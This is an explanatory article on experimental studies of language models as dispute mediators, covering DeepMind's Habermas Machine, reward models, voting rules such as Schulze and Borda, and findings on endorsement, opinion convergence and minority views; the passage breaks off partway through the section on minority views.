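# Experimental studies of language models as dispute mediators

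## What mediators do, and how a study can tell whether one has helped

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. People use it in divorces, workplace conflicts, small claims and commercial disputes, and many countries require people to try it before a case can go to court. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do parts of this work. They have had models write joint statements for divided groups, reword angry messages, intervene in live arguments and propose settlement terms. It is hard to establish whether a model helped, because a mediator can succeed by one measure and fail by another in the same dispute.

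### What happens in a mediation

Mediation is deliberately flexible, and guidance from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) sets out a sequence that the parties can adapt. They choose a mediator, submit short written accounts of the dispute and what they want, meet for one or more sessions, work out options and, if they agree, write down the terms. Any party can leave at any point.

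Mediation sessions begin with grievances. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates about how they work. Many preferred to hear both sides in one room, so that the parties relearn how to talk to each other. Others go back and forth between two rooms. A private exchange between the mediator and one party is called a caucus. In a caucus, people can concede things they would never concede in front of an opponent they distrust, and the mediator can ask blunt questions, such as whether someone could really pay the sum under discussion. Under UNCITRAL's guidance, the mediator should tell the other party that a private conversation is taking place, and must not disclose anything a party asks to keep confidential.

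The mediator tries to work back from the grievances to each side's interests, meaning the reasons behind its demands. One of the interviewees explained this with a parable from mediation textbooks, in which two people want the same orange. Cutting it in half looks fair until someone asks why they want it and learns that one needs the pulp and the other the rind. Mediators also reframe, which means rewording a message or a position so that the other side can listen to it, without changing its substance. Another interviewee imagined software that would do this. If a separated parent cursed the other for not collecting the children, the software would remove the insult but keep the complaint, saying only that the speaker had thought the other was collecting them.

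The parties then discuss options and terms. They can make settlement proposals to each other directly or through the mediator, who may recommend terms if they ask. If they settle, the mediator may help draft the agreement, for instance by summarising what they have agreed. If they do not settle, the dispute ends in impasse.

Arbitration also starts with a third party hearing both sides, but an arbitrator then decides who wins. UNCITRAL notes that many jurisdictions forbid a mediator to act later as arbitrator or judge in the same dispute unless the parties agree. The rule makes sense because few people would confide in a mediator in a caucus if that person might later rule on their case. The difference between the roles matters for the evidence on language models because some of the cleanest tests of bias have the model act as an arbitrator, whose verdicts are easy to score. Those tests alone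 cannot show how far a model's bias as an arbitrator carries over to its conduct as a mediator.

### Facilitative and evaluative mediators

Mediators differ a good deal in how far they push the parties. The usual vocabulary comes from the law professor Leonard Riskin, whose *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (1996) sorted mediators on a grid. One axis runs from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator helps the parties communicate and leaves assessments and proposals to them, while an evaluative mediator assesses their positions and suggests terms. The other axis is how broadly the mediator defines the problem, from the narrow legal claim to everything the parties care about.

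Riskin's descriptions in the periodical Alternatives show how the corners of the grid differ in practice. An evaluative mediator with a narrow view of the problem studies the pleadings and tells each side how strong its case is and what a court would probably do. A facilitative mediator with the same narrow view also wants the parties to become realistic about their cases, but asks them questions, usually in caucus, and does not offer predictions. An evaluative mediator with a broad view designs a solution around the parties' interests, while a facilitative one helps them design it.

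Mediators do not keep strictly to either the facilitative or the evaluative model. *What works in alternative dispute resolution* cites a review of 27 studies of civil mediation in which mediators who called themselves facilitative still weighed up the case, suggested options or predicted the outcome in up to a third of cases. *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, a Wolters Kluwer post, calls the two models very misleading. The terms are still useful for describing behaviour, including that of software. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had a language model and human volunteers mediate the same kind of dispute with the same instructions. The language model suggested trade-offs so much more often than the humans did that they place it closer to the evaluative style.

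### The three jobs given to language models

No experiment hands a model the whole of this work. Researchers have mostly picked out one of three jobs.

In the first, the model drafts a group statement, a short text that people with differing opinions might jointly endorse. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. The task resembles the last stage of a mediation, when someone has to find wording that everyone can sign, but the participants are usually citizens who disagree about a policy. They don't owe each other money, and they face no consequences if they decline to endorse the statement.

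The second job is rewording, in which the model offers a calmer or clearer version of what one person wants to tell another. This involves little besides reframing, and the two people still conduct the argument themselves.

The third job is closest to what the word "mediator" suggests. The model follows a dispute, decides when to step in, and asks questions, calms people down or puts forward a settlement proposal, a concrete set of terms that either party may refuse. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others. Writing a statement that most of a group likes, for example, does not show that a model can tell when to keep quiet during a quarrel.

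### What counts as having helped

The measures in these studies fall into a handful of types.

- Endorsement is how far the members of a group agree with a statement written for them, or how often they prefer it to a rival statement.
- Agreement and impasse are the two ways a dispute can end. Researchers usually report the impasse rate, the share of disputes in which somebody walks away.
- Joint gains are the total value that an agreement gives both parties, each measured by its own priorities. To compute them a researcher has to know the priorities. Hale and Gratch had the human disputants divide 100 points among the issues beforehand, and scored a walk-away as zero for each side.
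- Perceived fairness is a rating, by the disputants or by onlookers, of how evenly the mediator behaved or of how just the result was. People can answer those two questions differently.
- Trust is also a rating: whether the parties felt that they could rely on the mediator.
- Impartiality between the parties is a matter of what the mediator did. An impartial mediator would have treated the two sides the same way had they changed places.

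An invented dispute shows how these can differ. A joiner fitted a kitchen in a café. The worktop cracked, so the owner withheld the last payment and posted an angry review. Each side divides 100 points among the three issues. The joiner puts 50 on getting the payment, 40 on having the review removed and 10 on not having to replace the worktop. The owner puts 60 on a new worktop, 30 on keeping the money and 10 on leaving the review up. A halfway result on an issue earns each side half the points it put on that issue.

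| How the dispute ends | Joiner | Café owner | Joint gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything halved: half the payment, a patched worktop, a softened review | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A trade: full payment, a new worktop, no review | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| A lopsided deal: full payment, a patched worktop, no review | 95 | 30 | 125 |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the parties sign the lopsided deal because the mediator wrongly told the owner that a court would side with the joiner. A study that counts agreements would record a success. A study that measures joint gains would record a moderate success, since the deal yields 125 points in total and simple halving yields 100. The owner may well rate the process as fair, because she found the mediator courteous and believed the legal forecast. Yet she got half of what the trade would have given her, and the trade would have left the joiner 5 points worse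 off.

The points do not prove bias either, because the mediator may have overlooked the trade. The trade also splits the points 90 to 60, which looks less even than 50 to 50, although both parties do better under it. UNCITRAL similarly says of mediators' conduct that treating the parties fairly does not mean treating them equally, since one may need more of the mediator's time. To find out whether a mediator favours a side, a researcher has to run the same dispute again with the parties' order or identities exchanged (a swap test). This is easy with a model but hardly possible with human mediators, who remember the first run.

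The bottom row of the table can also mislead. Several of the professionals whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed judged their work by whether the parties could talk civilly or maintain a tolerable relationship afterwards. One described people who come to air a grievance, agree to disagree, and go back to work with nothing in writing, an outcome that scores zero in a points table.

Research on human mediators has found the same gaps between measures. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), written for a task force of the American Bar Association, reviewed 47 studies of mediators' actions and their outcomes. No type of action had consistent effects. Reframing and similar techniques made settlement more likely in some studies and less likely in others. Caucusing during the mediation made settlement more likely in labour disputes but had no effect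 on it in other disputes, and it tended to either worsen disputants' opinion of the process or leave it unchanged.

In *2017 Report of the ABA Section of Dispute Resolution Task Force*, Wissler (2018) tallied the effects of mediators' behaviour across 47 studies. The results most relevant to language models are those for evaluative behaviour, in which mediators recommended terms, suggested options or gave opinions. She counted 19 positive, 2 negative and 21 null effects on settlement and related outcomes, but 7 positive, 8 negative and 12 null effects on disputants' perceptions and relationships. Asking the disputants for their own suggestions had no negative effects on either, though few studies had looked. These counts are rough, because the task force gave every study equal weight however rigorous it was. All 47 studies also concerned mediation in person, whereas most experiments with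 models use typed text. Still, the counts suggest that if language models tend to propose terms, a study that records only settlements is likely to overstate how much they help.

People can also rate two mediators as equally fair but trust one less, and the first evidence of this for a machine mediator predates language models. In *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (Zancanaro, Stock and colleagues, 2019), 48 pairs of Hebrew- and Arabic-speaking students each composed an illustrated story about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, with prompts from either a human mediator or a simple rule-based program. Fairness ratings for the two were equivalent, within a margin of a medium-sized effect, but the students trusted the program less (4.44 against 5.15 on a six-point scale). Knowing that it was a machine can hardly explain the gap, since 36 of the 48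 students who had the program thought it was a person.

### Study designs, and the human on the other side

Each study design captures only some of these measures. In experiments on group statements, participants write down their views, then read a model's draft and rate it, which shows how far they endorse the text. Rewording experiments compare conversations with and without a model's suggested phrasings, and can show whether the exchange became more civil or the speakers felt better understood. In blind-rating studies, onlookers compare a model's intervention in a recorded dispute with a human's, without knowing which is which. They can judge the quality of the message, but the disputants never received it, so the ratings can't show how it would have affected them.

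Live experiments randomly assign people to a dispute with a model as mediator, a human mediator, or no mediator, and then compare how the disputes end. This is the strongest design for showing that a mediator changed an outcome, although the participants are nearly always playing a role for small sums. Survey experiments describe a machine mediator or its proposal and ask people whether they would accept it, so they measure attitudes. Simulations use models as the disputants too, which lets researchers run far more disputes than they could with people, but people may not react as models do. The best way to test for bias is to have a model arbitrate a case, change one feature of the case, and see whether the verdict changes. Interviews with working mediators and records from systems in use come closest to real practice, but they seldom have a control group.

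Zancanaro and colleagues ran a live experiment with no unmediated group for comparison. In pilot sessions without a mediator, the pairs could not keep going, and the researchers thought it wrong to put people through a stressful exercise that would probably fail. The program and the human mediators did about equally well on most measures, but without that comparison the experiment cannot show how much either of them helped.

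When a study includes human mediators, the meaning of its results depends heavily on who they are. Zancanaro and colleagues used doctoral students in political psychology who had spent years guiding groups of Jews and Arabs. Many later studies use novice mediators without professional training, often crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Hale and Gratch recruited 50 novices, gave them a short page of instructions and promised a bonus of up to three dollars if the disputants settled. The disputes they mediated ended in impasse 58 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for disputes with no mediator. The samples are too small for this difference to be meaningful, but the experiment offers no sign that the human mediators raised the settlement rate. A model that outperforms them may be a good mediator, or may only be better than an untrained person who has just read a page of instructions.

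Professional mediators differ from crowd workers in training and experience. Those whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed had an average of 13.6 years of experience, on top of the roughly 40 hours of training that is usual in the United States, and they described much of their skill as improvisation that the training had not covered. An experiment with professionals would still have limits, because in a typed chat with strict turns they could not use the tone of voice or the private room that they rely on. Hale and Gratch's set-up also let both the model and the crowd workers read the parties' priorities from the start, whereas a working mediator has to draw these out. Hale and Gratch hold that anyone who wants to use such a system in high-stakes professional settings would first have to test it against trained mediators.

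## How a language model writes a statement that a divided group will endorse

A group statement has to satisfy people who gave different answers to the same question. A chatbot asked to summarise five opinions produces a single summary without checking whether the five people would endorse it. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes many drafts, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and keeps the draft that wins when those predicted rankings are counted as votes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and the experiments in which British participants tended to prefer its statements to those of nonprofessional human mediators.

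### From private opinions to a shared text

In the experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly an hour working through three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They knew that an algorithm would write the statements.

1. Each member wrote an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words. The average was 65.
2. A language model read the question and all the opinions, and wrote sixteen candidate statements.
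3. A second and much smaller model, the reward model, took one member's opinion at a time and predicted how that member would rank the sixteen.
4. The system treated the predicted rankings as ballots and counted them with a voting rule called the Schulze method. It kept the winner and discarded the other fifteen drafts.
5. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to get several winners. The members rated and ranked these themselves, and the same voting rule picked one statement from their real ballots.
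6. Each member wrote a private critique of that statement. The system then drafted and selected again, this time with the critiques and the earlier winner as further input.
7. The members ranked the revised statements, and finally chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this amounts to voting on two levels, first with simulated ballots on sixteen drafts at a time and then with human ballots on four finalists. The model writes 64 statements to produce the four that members see.

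Tessler and colleagues call the system a caucus mediator because the members communicate only with the machine. Its caucus is more limited than the one professional mediators describe, because the system asks no follow-up questions and uses whatever members write in private to draft a text that everyone will read. It also does not check facts or keep members on topic, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

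### What the two models learned from

Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. Tessler and colleagues then fine-tuned them, training them further on a narrower set of examples. These came from earlier runs of the same procedure, in which 2,473 adults in the United Kingdom discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. Chinchilla had also written most of the questions. The researchers wrote 175, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more like them, and ended up with about 5,500 distinct questions after removing any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments.

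The drafting model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Each training example paired a question, a group's opinions and any critiques with a statement that participants had rated as high in quality. This taught the model to write competent group statements, but a particular member can still reject a well-written statement.

Predicting who would reject what is the work of the reward model. In general, a reward model is one that researchers train to predict how highly people will rate a piece of text. Most reward models predict the taste of a generic user. The one in the Habermas Machine takes a specific person's opinion as input and predicts that person's ranking. It has 1.4 billion parameters, and it outputs a single score for each statement. To train it, the researchers broke each participant's ranking into pairs, so that someone who had ranked four statements had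 in effect made six choices between two. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns the gap between two scores, s(X) and s(Y), into a probability:

P(the member prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y)))

If two statements have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring statement a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of three gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the parameters to maximise the predicted probability of the choices people made. When the system is running, only the order of the sixteen scores matters, because the election uses rankings.

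Training on individual rankings seems to have mattered more than model size. Tessler and colleagues compared their models with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that they prompted without further training, and found evidence that the older fine-tuned system did better. According to the online explainer *habermas machine*, Gemini received the question and one person's opinion, then ranked the candidate statements either when asked to or by the probability it assigned to each statement's wording. With both methods, it predicted people's rankings significantly worse than the small reward model did. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

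The accuracy of these predictions matters because they serve as votes. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, observe that language models in such systems both write the collective statements and supply the ratings that decide between them. If the reward model mispredicts one member's preferences, perhaps because she wrote two hurried sentences, the simulated election counts a vote she would not have cast, and nobody in the group can tell. She can still rank the finalists and criticise the winner, but she cannot restore an eliminated draft because she never saw it. Revel and Pénigaud would use the collective statements to help a group understand itself, and they warn against treating them as binding decisions.

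### The 2022 precursor

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) introduced the combination of a drafting model and a personal reward model in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, and asked their opinions on questions such as whether to re-nationalise the railways.

One example, drawn at random from the questions that had divided a group, was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant said yes, because fast driving pollutes and kills. Another thought the limits were mostly fine. A third wanted to lower limits only in built-up areas and enforce them better. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter, and that people should be taught how speed affects fuel use and pollution. The statement included some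 of the first participant's reasons but went against their view that the limit should be lowered.

Bakker and colleagues trained the models in a loop, which they ran twice. The drafting model produced candidate statements, and participants used seven-point scales to rate each one's quality and their agreement with it. The researchers then fine-tuned the drafting model on the candidates rated six or higher for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the drafts would keep taking a variety of positions, and used the agreement ratings to train the reward model.

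While collecting the data, the researchers also left out the opinions of up to two members when generating some of the statements, without telling the group. They did this to check whether the model was tailoring its statements to the group or merely writing text that anyone would like. In the evaluation, members whose opinions the model had not received agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The model was therefore tailoring its statements, though the effect was modest.

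Groups preferred the system's statements to those Chinchilla wrote with a prompt alone more than 70 per cent of the time. In 41 per cent of the rounds that began with members on opposite sides, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Participants also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time, but this was a weak test because members had not written their opinions to win over the group.

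The 2022 system differed from the Habermas Machine in how it chose among its sixteen drafts. It held no election. For each draft it took the predicted agreement of every member, u₁ to uₙ, and combined these numbers with a social welfare function, a formula that economists use to turn individual satisfaction into a total for the group:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The setting α determines how much weight the least satisfied members get. At α = 0 the formula is a plain average, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group, so the winning draft is the one whose lowest score is highest. This is the Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls.

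The researchers found that the choice of formula made no reliable difference to participants' average or lowest rating. They suggest that the drafts with the highest predicted average already took account of both the majority and the minority. This would happen whenever the same draft ranked first on both counts.

For the Habermas Machine, DeepMind replaced averaged scores with ranked ballots. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that averaging assumes the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and that it may reward participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike something. They also say that designers can adjust the aggregation rule, for instance to give a minority more influence.

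### How the voting rule treats a minority

A hypothetical vote shows how much the voting rule can matter. Five neighbours disagree about traffic in their high street. Three want the cars gone, and the other two keep shops there. The model writes three drafts, and the neighbours rate each one on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

| Draft | Three residents | Two shopkeepers |
|---|---|---|
| A: close the street to cars every day | 1st choice, rated 7 | 3rd choice, rated 3 |
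| B: close it at weekends | 2nd choice, rated 5 | 1st choice, rated 5 |
| C: keep it open and widen the pavements | 3rd choice, rated 2 | 2nd choice, rated 4 |

The Schulze method first compares the drafts in pairs. Draft A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so it wins. Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest victory. The Borda count instead gives a draft two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. B would win under this system, since nobody ranks it last.

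| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head contests won (Schulze) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Points (Borda) | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Average rating (utilitarian) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | A |
| Lowest rating (Rawlsian) | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |

The neighbours' opinions are the same in every row. The Schulze method selects a statement that two of the five disagree with, while the Borda count selects one that all five can accept. The average rating also favours the residents, because their enthusiasm for A outweighs the shopkeepers' mild objection. In the formula that Bakker and colleagues used, B overtakes A just before α reaches 1, and at α = 1 it leads by 5.00 to 4.99.

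Chooi and colleagues criticise the Schulze method as a majority rule, arguing that even a slight majority can override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues reply that this was true on average and that the method does not guarantee it for any particular group.

They propose a guarantee that the economist Hervé Moulin devised in 1981, the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A coalition that makes up a fraction t of the group needs more than 1 − t of the alternatives, so larger coalitions need a smaller share. The two shopkeepers are 40 per cent of the neighbours, so they need more than 60 per cent of the drafts. Both prefer B and C to A. Those are two of the three drafts, or 67 per cent, so the shopkeepers can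 block A. All five neighbours prefer B to C, so together they can block C. The three residents prefer only A to B, which is 33 per cent of the drafts, and they need more than 40 per cent, so they cannot block B, the only draft left.

DeepMind chose the Schulze method to address a different problem. A language model that writes sixteen drafts will often write several that are nearly the same, and under many voting rules these near-copies distort the result. Suppose the model adds A2, a clumsier version of A that everyone ranks directly below A. With four drafts, a first place is worth three points, and the Borda count now puts A ahead of B by 11 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without A2.

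The proportional veto core is also vulnerable to copies. Once A2 is on the list, the shopkeepers prefer only two of the four drafts (50 per cent) to A, so they lose their veto. The residents prefer both A and A2 to B, so they can now block B, and A is the only draft left. Chooi and colleagues accept that the result depends on the mix of drafts. In their view, the mix measures how much influence each coalition deserves, so designers must choose one that voters would broadly accept.

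They also give a case where ignoring copies does harm. A model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable, the Schulze method in effect treats them as one option, and the insulting summary wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, a small minority could block it. So under a veto rule, how well a minority is protected depends partly on what the model tends to write.

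To compare the rules on a larger scale, Chooi and colleagues ran simulated elections on six political topics. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, played 100 voters with different backgrounds, who ranked 100 statements. Each voting rule had access to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers scored each winning statement by the smallest share of voters that would have to be subtracted from every coalition to leave none able to block it, so lower scores were better. A rule designed to find the veto core did best, with scores close to zero. The Borda count came next, then the Schulze method, and then two rules familiar from political elections, instant run-off and plurality. Plurality, which counts only first choices, did worse than picking a statement at random. By this measure, the Borda count would be an easy improvement on the Schulze method. But the voters were all simulated,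 and the measure assumes that the veto core is the right definition of common ground.

### One statement for the whole group, or several for its parts

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) had a model produce a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than a single text. The slate represents the parts of a group in proportion to their size, and each statement on it expresses a whole point of view. The researchers expected that if each person could be partly represented by several statements, the slate would fill up with vague, inoffensive ones.

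Their condition for a fair slate is called balanced justified representation. Given a slate of k statements, n people are each assigned to one statement, in groups as equal in size as possible. The slate fails if there is a coalition of at least n/k people who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, but who each rate their assigned statement below that level.

The procedure for building the slate uses the model for two tasks, much like those of the two models in the Habermas Machine. The model writes the statement that best suits some part of a given set of people, and it predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. The procedure first looks for n/k people and a statement such that the least satisfied of them is as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those people aside, and repeats the search among the rest. For the five neighbours,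 a slate of two would begin with A, which the three residents rate at 7. The shopkeepers remain, and B is the best of the three drafts for them. A slate of one would have to serve all five people, so the procedure would choose B, as the Rawlsian rule does.

Fish and colleagues proved that the procedure always meets their condition if the model answers both kinds of request perfectly. They then measured how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered them. Given a participant's written answers and ratings of four statements, it predicted that person's rating of a fifth with an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

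Writing the statements was harder. GPT-4o wrote well for people who already agreed, but it struggled to identify such groups, so the researchers first formed them with a conventional clustering method. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), which presents PROSE, a later slate-writing system, reports the same weakness in GPT-4o.

In a trial on abortion policy, 100 residents of the United States wrote down their views, and the system reduced these to five statements. Fish and colleagues then recruited another 100 people and matched them to the five statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. This figure can't be compared with endorsement of a group statement, because nobody in the trial had to accept a text that their opponents would also accept. A mediator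 could use such statements early on to learn which camps exist and what each thinks, but would still have to find wording that all of them could sign.

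## Experiments on group statements: preference, agreement and minority views

In 2023 Tessler and colleagues ran seven experiments on the Habermas Machine with adults living in the United Kingdom. They registered the sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. No single result is based on all 5,734 participants usually cited for the study. The experiments in the table involved about 2,950 people. Another 155 only judged finished statements, and most of the rest supplied the data used to train the models.

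| Experiment | Participants | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Human mediator | 439 in 75 groups | Whether members prefer the model's statement to one that a person wrote |
| Main task, in three cohorts | 1,692 in 349 groups | Which parts of the system matter, whether critiques improve a statement, and whether opinions converge |
| Critique exclusion | 245 in 50 groups | Whether revised statements improve because of what the critiques contain |
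| Opinion exposure | 372 in 75 groups | Whether opinions converge when people only read one another's views |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Whether the results hold in a representative sample |

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing site. The researchers recruited a representative sample only for the citizens' assembly, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as representative.

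### A narrow win over human mediators

To compare the model with human mediators, the researchers recruited groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators to write effective group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The bonuses could raise a mediator's basic pay by about half. Each group worked through four questions, and for each question the members saw a statement from the model beside one from their mediator. The experiment had no critique round.

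Members preferred the model's statement 56 per cent of the time. The other 44 per cent of the time they preferred the human's statement, which was written by a randomly chosen participant with some instruction and a financial incentive. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the estimated probability of preferring the model's statement was 57.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 53.5 to 61.4. The preference is therefore probably real but modest.

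The ratings also favoured the model's statements, with the odds of a higher rating 1.36 times as great for endorsement and 1.54 times as great for quality. Length may explain some of this advantage, because it affected all the ratings. The model's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had run several pilots to get people to write more. The advantage in endorsement remained after a statistical adjustment for length, but the main text of the article reports no such result for quality or for the rankings that produced the 56 per cent.

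The explainer *habermas machine* calls the mediators untrained and notes that they came from the same pool as the other participants, while Tessler and colleagues describe training for the task. In both accounts they were novices, so the experiment did not test professional mediators. Professionals would also have had little chance to use their skills, because the task was to write a paragraph without asking anyone questions.

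The 155 outside raters scored statements from this experiment on nine qualities. They rated the model's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising.

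These results support a weaker claim about fairness than the article's summary, which credits the system with higher "perceived fairness". The model had no detectable advantage on the most direct question about fairness. Raters did notice the mediator's own opinion showing through, which is a real failing in a mediator but distinct from unfairness.

It is also unclear why people liked the model's statements. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method and tuning, and so think it more objective than it is. Researchers could test part of this by telling some people that a statement came from a machine and others that the same statement came from a person, but none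 of the seven experiments did so.

### What the critiques added

In the final choice, members of the three main cohorts preferred the version revised after critiques to the original winner 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time. These margins are larger than the model's margin over human mediators, though the comparisons are of different kinds.

People might prefer a revised statement because they put effort into it or because they saw it last. The critique exclusion experiment controlled for this. All participants wrote critiques, then ranked revised statements, some of which were generated using the critiques and some without them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after adjustment for length, so the benefit came at least partly from the content of the critiques.

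The main cohorts also included ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. Tessler and colleagues conclude from these in their 2026 assessment that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. This fits the pattern with the critiques, since both steps add information about what particular members want.

### Whether the model brought groups closer together

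People can endorse a statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues asked them before and after the session how far they agreed with a plain position such as "Taxes are too high". They defined group agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

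Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points in the three cohorts. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the agreement index by 40 points, so an average rise of about 8 points equals one net change of side for every five group discussions. Groups entirely on one side also became more common, rising from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent of groups in the first cohort.

People's own accounts were consistent with a modest shift. In 30 per cent of cases they said their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60 per cent they said it had not changed. Yet in two-thirds of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. Perhaps some had not changed their minds but thought the model had expressed their view better than they had in five minutes. The second set of ratings came straight after the session, so nobody knows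 how long the changes lasted.

People might have changed their views simply because the statements exposed them to other people's opinions. In the opinion exposure experiment, members rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Group agreement fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant.

This control is useful but limited. The article's summary describes it as a direct exchange of views, but the participants only read and rated each other's paragraphs. They had no conversation, which most people would try before calling in a mediator. They also received no group statement and wrote no critiques, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the statement from the effect of criticising it.

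In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found that opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the model's. They suggest that the convergence may be due to the procedure, in which a third party collects private opinions and offers a joint text, rather than anything distinctive about the model. The *habermas machine* explainer likewise reports that the model and the human mediators raised group agreement about equally.

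The analysis is weaker than a planned comparison would have been. The rounds that humans won were not chosen at random, and humans may have won when the group was easier to satisfy. More seriously, those groups had also read the model's statement, so the convergence cannot be credited to the human's text alone. Settling this would require an experiment that gives some groups only a human's statements and others only the model's. Until then, the evidence favours the procedure over the model as the explanation for the convergence. No result shows that the model brings groups together better than a novice doing the same job, and one result suggests that it does not.

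The more strongly a member endorsed the final statement, the more that member's later position reflected the other members' initial views. This correlation is some evidence that a good joint statement helps people shift, but people who were already inclined to shift may also have been readier to endorse the statement.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to reflect the population, who meet to discuss public policy. To imitate one, the researchers found 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for such assemblies. The group matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region, and met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Real assemblies normally include expert testimony and a fact-finding phase, but this one had neither.

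Endorsement was about as high as in the crowdsourced groups, and group agreement rose similarly. The earlier results are therefore less likely to have depended on recruiting people who do paid online tasks, at least within one country.

All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether views in separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. The clearest shifts were in support for having fewer people in prison, which rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, which rose from 39 to 51 per cent. There was weaker evidence of growing support for encouraging national pride (42 to 57 per cent), a higher minimum wage (77 to 85) and reaching net zero (75 to 80). Views on Brexit did not shift.

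Shared movement of this kind could mean that people from different groups found the same arguments persuasive, or that the model was nudging them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards a position went on to move further towards it, and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring, but the estimate was slightly positive and the sample was small, so the test could have missed a modest influence. The assembly also lacked a comparison group that considered the nine questions without the machine, and people who spend an hour thinking about prison policy might change their minds unaided.

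### How minority views fared

Members began on different sides in about 77 per cent of the main cohorts' discussions. The researchers studied what then happened to the minority by following people's positions and analysing the text of the statements.

People moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Depending on the cohort, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The tendency is stronger than this difference implies, because if people changed sides at random, the minority would gain more often, as a majority has more members to lose. The researchers also checked whether groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements on its side, and found no relationship.

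To analyze the text, the researchers used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. For each position, they encoded one sentence that agreed with it and one that disagreed, drew a line between the two, and located every opinion and group statement along that line. They could then estimate how much weight a group statement gave to the minority's opinions.

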